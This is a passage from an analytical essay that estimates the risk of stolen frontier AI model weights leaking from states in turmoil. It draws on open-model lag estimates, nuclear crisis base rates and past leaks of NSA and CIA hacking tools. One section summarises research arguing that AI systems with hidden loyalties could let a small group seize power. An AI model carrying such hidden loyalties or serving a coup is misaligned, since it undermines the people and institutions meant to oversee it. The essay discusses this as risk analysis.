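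The test favours open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the statistical resamples. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leader's, the lag grew to six months. They also warn that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their most capable models. A state might steal one of these unreleased models.

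*How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's.

Hacking skill is more relevant to a dangerous leak than an average across benchmarks. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as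 a model released almost seven months earlier.

UK AISI cautions that the result covers only hacking and does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April. An early test suggests that open models had not matched them by the summer. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was significantly below the most recent frontier models. Only about three months had passed since April, so this is consistent with a lag of four to seven months.

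A stolen model would therefore probably keep its edge for about four to eight months. It would stay valuable for longer if the Chinese companies stopped publishing strong models, or if American efforts against distillation slowed those companies down.

A state could also steal each new model as it came out. It would then always hold one more capable than any available to download, and the exposure would last as long as the thefts continued.

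### A worked estimate

Suppose Russia, China and North Korea each hold a stolen frontier model. The rate of severe turmoil for the three together was 2.9 per cent per state-year. Three states over one year make up three state-years, so the chance of turmoil in at least one of them is 1 − e^(−0.029 × 3), or about 8 per cent. Over four months they make up one state-year, and the chance is about 3 per cent.

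The next step is the chance that turmoil leads to a leak. Three values cover most of the plausible range:

- The best estimate for a complete nuclear weapon reaching an unauthorised group is 7 per cent. This is almost certainly too low for something that an insider can copy.
- A value of 40 per cent treats weights more like bomb material and designs. One way to reach it is to assume an 80 per cent chance of a leak in a crisis that lasts for years and 20 per cent in one that ends within two weeks. Two of the six nuclear crises were long and four were short, so the average is (2 × 80 + 4 × 20) ÷ 6, or 40 per cent.
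- A value of 80 per cent assumes that even a short crisis would usually produce a leak. That seems too pessimistic, because during a mutiny that lasts one day most custodians will not even have decided whom to support.

Multiplying gives the chance that at least one of the three states has a crisis that leads to a leak:

| Chance that a crisis leads to a leak | Crisis within one year | Crisis within four months |
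|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 2.3% |

The four-month column counts even a crisis that starts on the last day of the window, which overstates the risk because any leak that followed would come after the model had lost its lead. If weights leaked as slowly as uranium did after the Soviet breakup, most leaks would involve models that other developers had already matched.

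The following table starts from the middle case (40 per cent, three states, one year) and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Resulting chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a crisis leads to a leak | 7–80% | 0.6–6.7% |
| Yearly rate of turmoil | 0.9–6.1% | 1.1–6.7% |
| Number of holder states | 1–3 | 1.1–3.3% |
| Time the model stays ahead | 4–12 months | 1.1–3.3% |

The estimate is most sensitive to the chance that a crisis leads to a leak, which changes the result elevenfold. The rate of turmoil comes second, changing it sixfold across its 95 per cent interval. The nuclear record helps least with the chance of a leak. Evidence about how insiders treat valuable files when their government is in trouble would improve the estimate more than further work on how often states fall into turmoil.

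At 2.9 per cent a year, a single state's chance of severe turmoil rises to about 13 per cent over five years. But a model lost at the end of that period would be five years old and far behind what anyone could download, unless the state had kept stealing newer ones.

### State hacking tools that leaked

Spy agencies have held dangerous files for decades, and some of those files have leaked. In one way, these files are a better reference class for stolen AI models than warheads are, because both the files and the models are digital.

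In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The tools it released the following April included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Within a month the WannaCry attack had used EternalBlue to spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals, and in June the NotPetya attack used it too. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

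In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a set of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the leak. A CIA task force reported in October 2017 that he had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, which is more than enough for many large models. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks published the material, about a year after the theft. The task force said that if the thief had given the material to a foreign state and nobody had published it, the agency might still not have known.

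The United States was not in severe turmoil in either case. Nor was Iran in 2019, when somebody published the code of tools that security companies link to an Iranian intelligence operation. Russia and China have had milder leaks. Papers from the Russian contractor NTC Vulkan in 2023 and the Chinese contractor i-Soon in 2024 described hacking programmes for their governments, but did not include a comparable set of working tools.

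Seven countries with serious hacking programmes (the United States, Britain, Israel, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea) had three major leaks between 2010 and 2024. Three leaks in 105 state-years give a rough rate of 3.3 per cent a year for each state, using the Jeffreys prior, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.8 to 7.6 per cent. At that rate, three states holding stolen models would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one leak among them in a year, roughly three times the middle estimate for turmoil.

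That comparison probably overstates the danger in calm times. Two of the three leaks came from the United States, where an insider can find a sympathetic publisher more easily than in North Korea. Hacking tools are also more exposed than model weights, because operators plant them on other people's computers, where somebody may find and copy them. And the countries and years were chosen after the leaks were known, a mistake the nuclear count was designed to avoid.

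Russia, China and North Korea had no known leak of this size in their 45 state-years. The Jeffreys estimate from those three alone is 0.5 ÷ 45, or 1.1 per cent a year for each state. That gives about 3.3 per cent a year for the three together, the same as the middle estimate for turmoil. The true figure may well be higher, because the count includes only leaks that became public. The CIA's experience suggests that an agency can fail to notice a theft if the thief doesn't publish the files.

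On this evidence, state collapse is unlikely to be the main way a stolen model would spread beyond the state holding it. An insider could copy it onto a drive, or a rival intelligence service could steal it, at any time, including in calm years. Leaders might also share it deliberately, as North Korea's did with nuclear technology for Syria, or fail to supervise someone who sells it, as happened when A. Q. Khan sold nuclear designs. A rival service could instead steal the model from the company that made it, which may guard it no better than the holder state does.

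A week of turmoil could still be more dangerous than a week of calm. Turmoil removes the fear of punishment that keeps most insiders from copying the model, and several might do so at once. It accounts for a modest share of the total risk mainly because it is rare.

### Would advanced AI change the rate of turmoil?

All of these figures assume that states holding powerful AI will be about as stable as nuclear-armed states have been. Advanced AI could make them either more stable or less stable.

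The best case for expecting more coups is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in 2025 at the research organisation Forethought. They argue that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that soldiers and officials can stop an attempt by refusing. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group would no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry especially about systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties built in, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models.

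The nuclear cases give this argument some support, because officers who stalled or refused were an important safeguard in 1961 and 1991. A military that relied on obedient machines would have fewer such officers.

The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Their evidence comes from a real autocracy, whereas Davidson and colleagues are reasoning about systems that do not fully exist yet.

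Street protest caused few of the severe episodes counted in nuclear-armed states. The challengers were more often insiders such as generals and ministers. Cameras that recognise protesters would not have stopped these insiders, although a system that read every officer's messages might have. Surveillance also cannot keep a leader alive, and the leader's death may be the most dangerous moment in North Korea or Russia.

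Which side of the disagreement is right depends largely on who controls the AI systems inside the state. If the leader does, he can watch his rivals more closely and depend less on their loyalty, so turmoil should become rarer. If the defence minister or the security service does, the leader has given a potential plotter a powerful tool.

Neither effect is likely to be large within four months of a theft, because rebuilding an army or a police force around a new technology takes longer. For a state that keeps stealing models over several years, either effect could be substantial. Halving the rate of turmoil would lower the middle estimate from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent a year, and doubling it would raise the estimate to 6.4 per cent. Both rates fall inside the interval estimated from four past crises, so the evidence on AI supports keeping that interval wide but not yet moving its centre.
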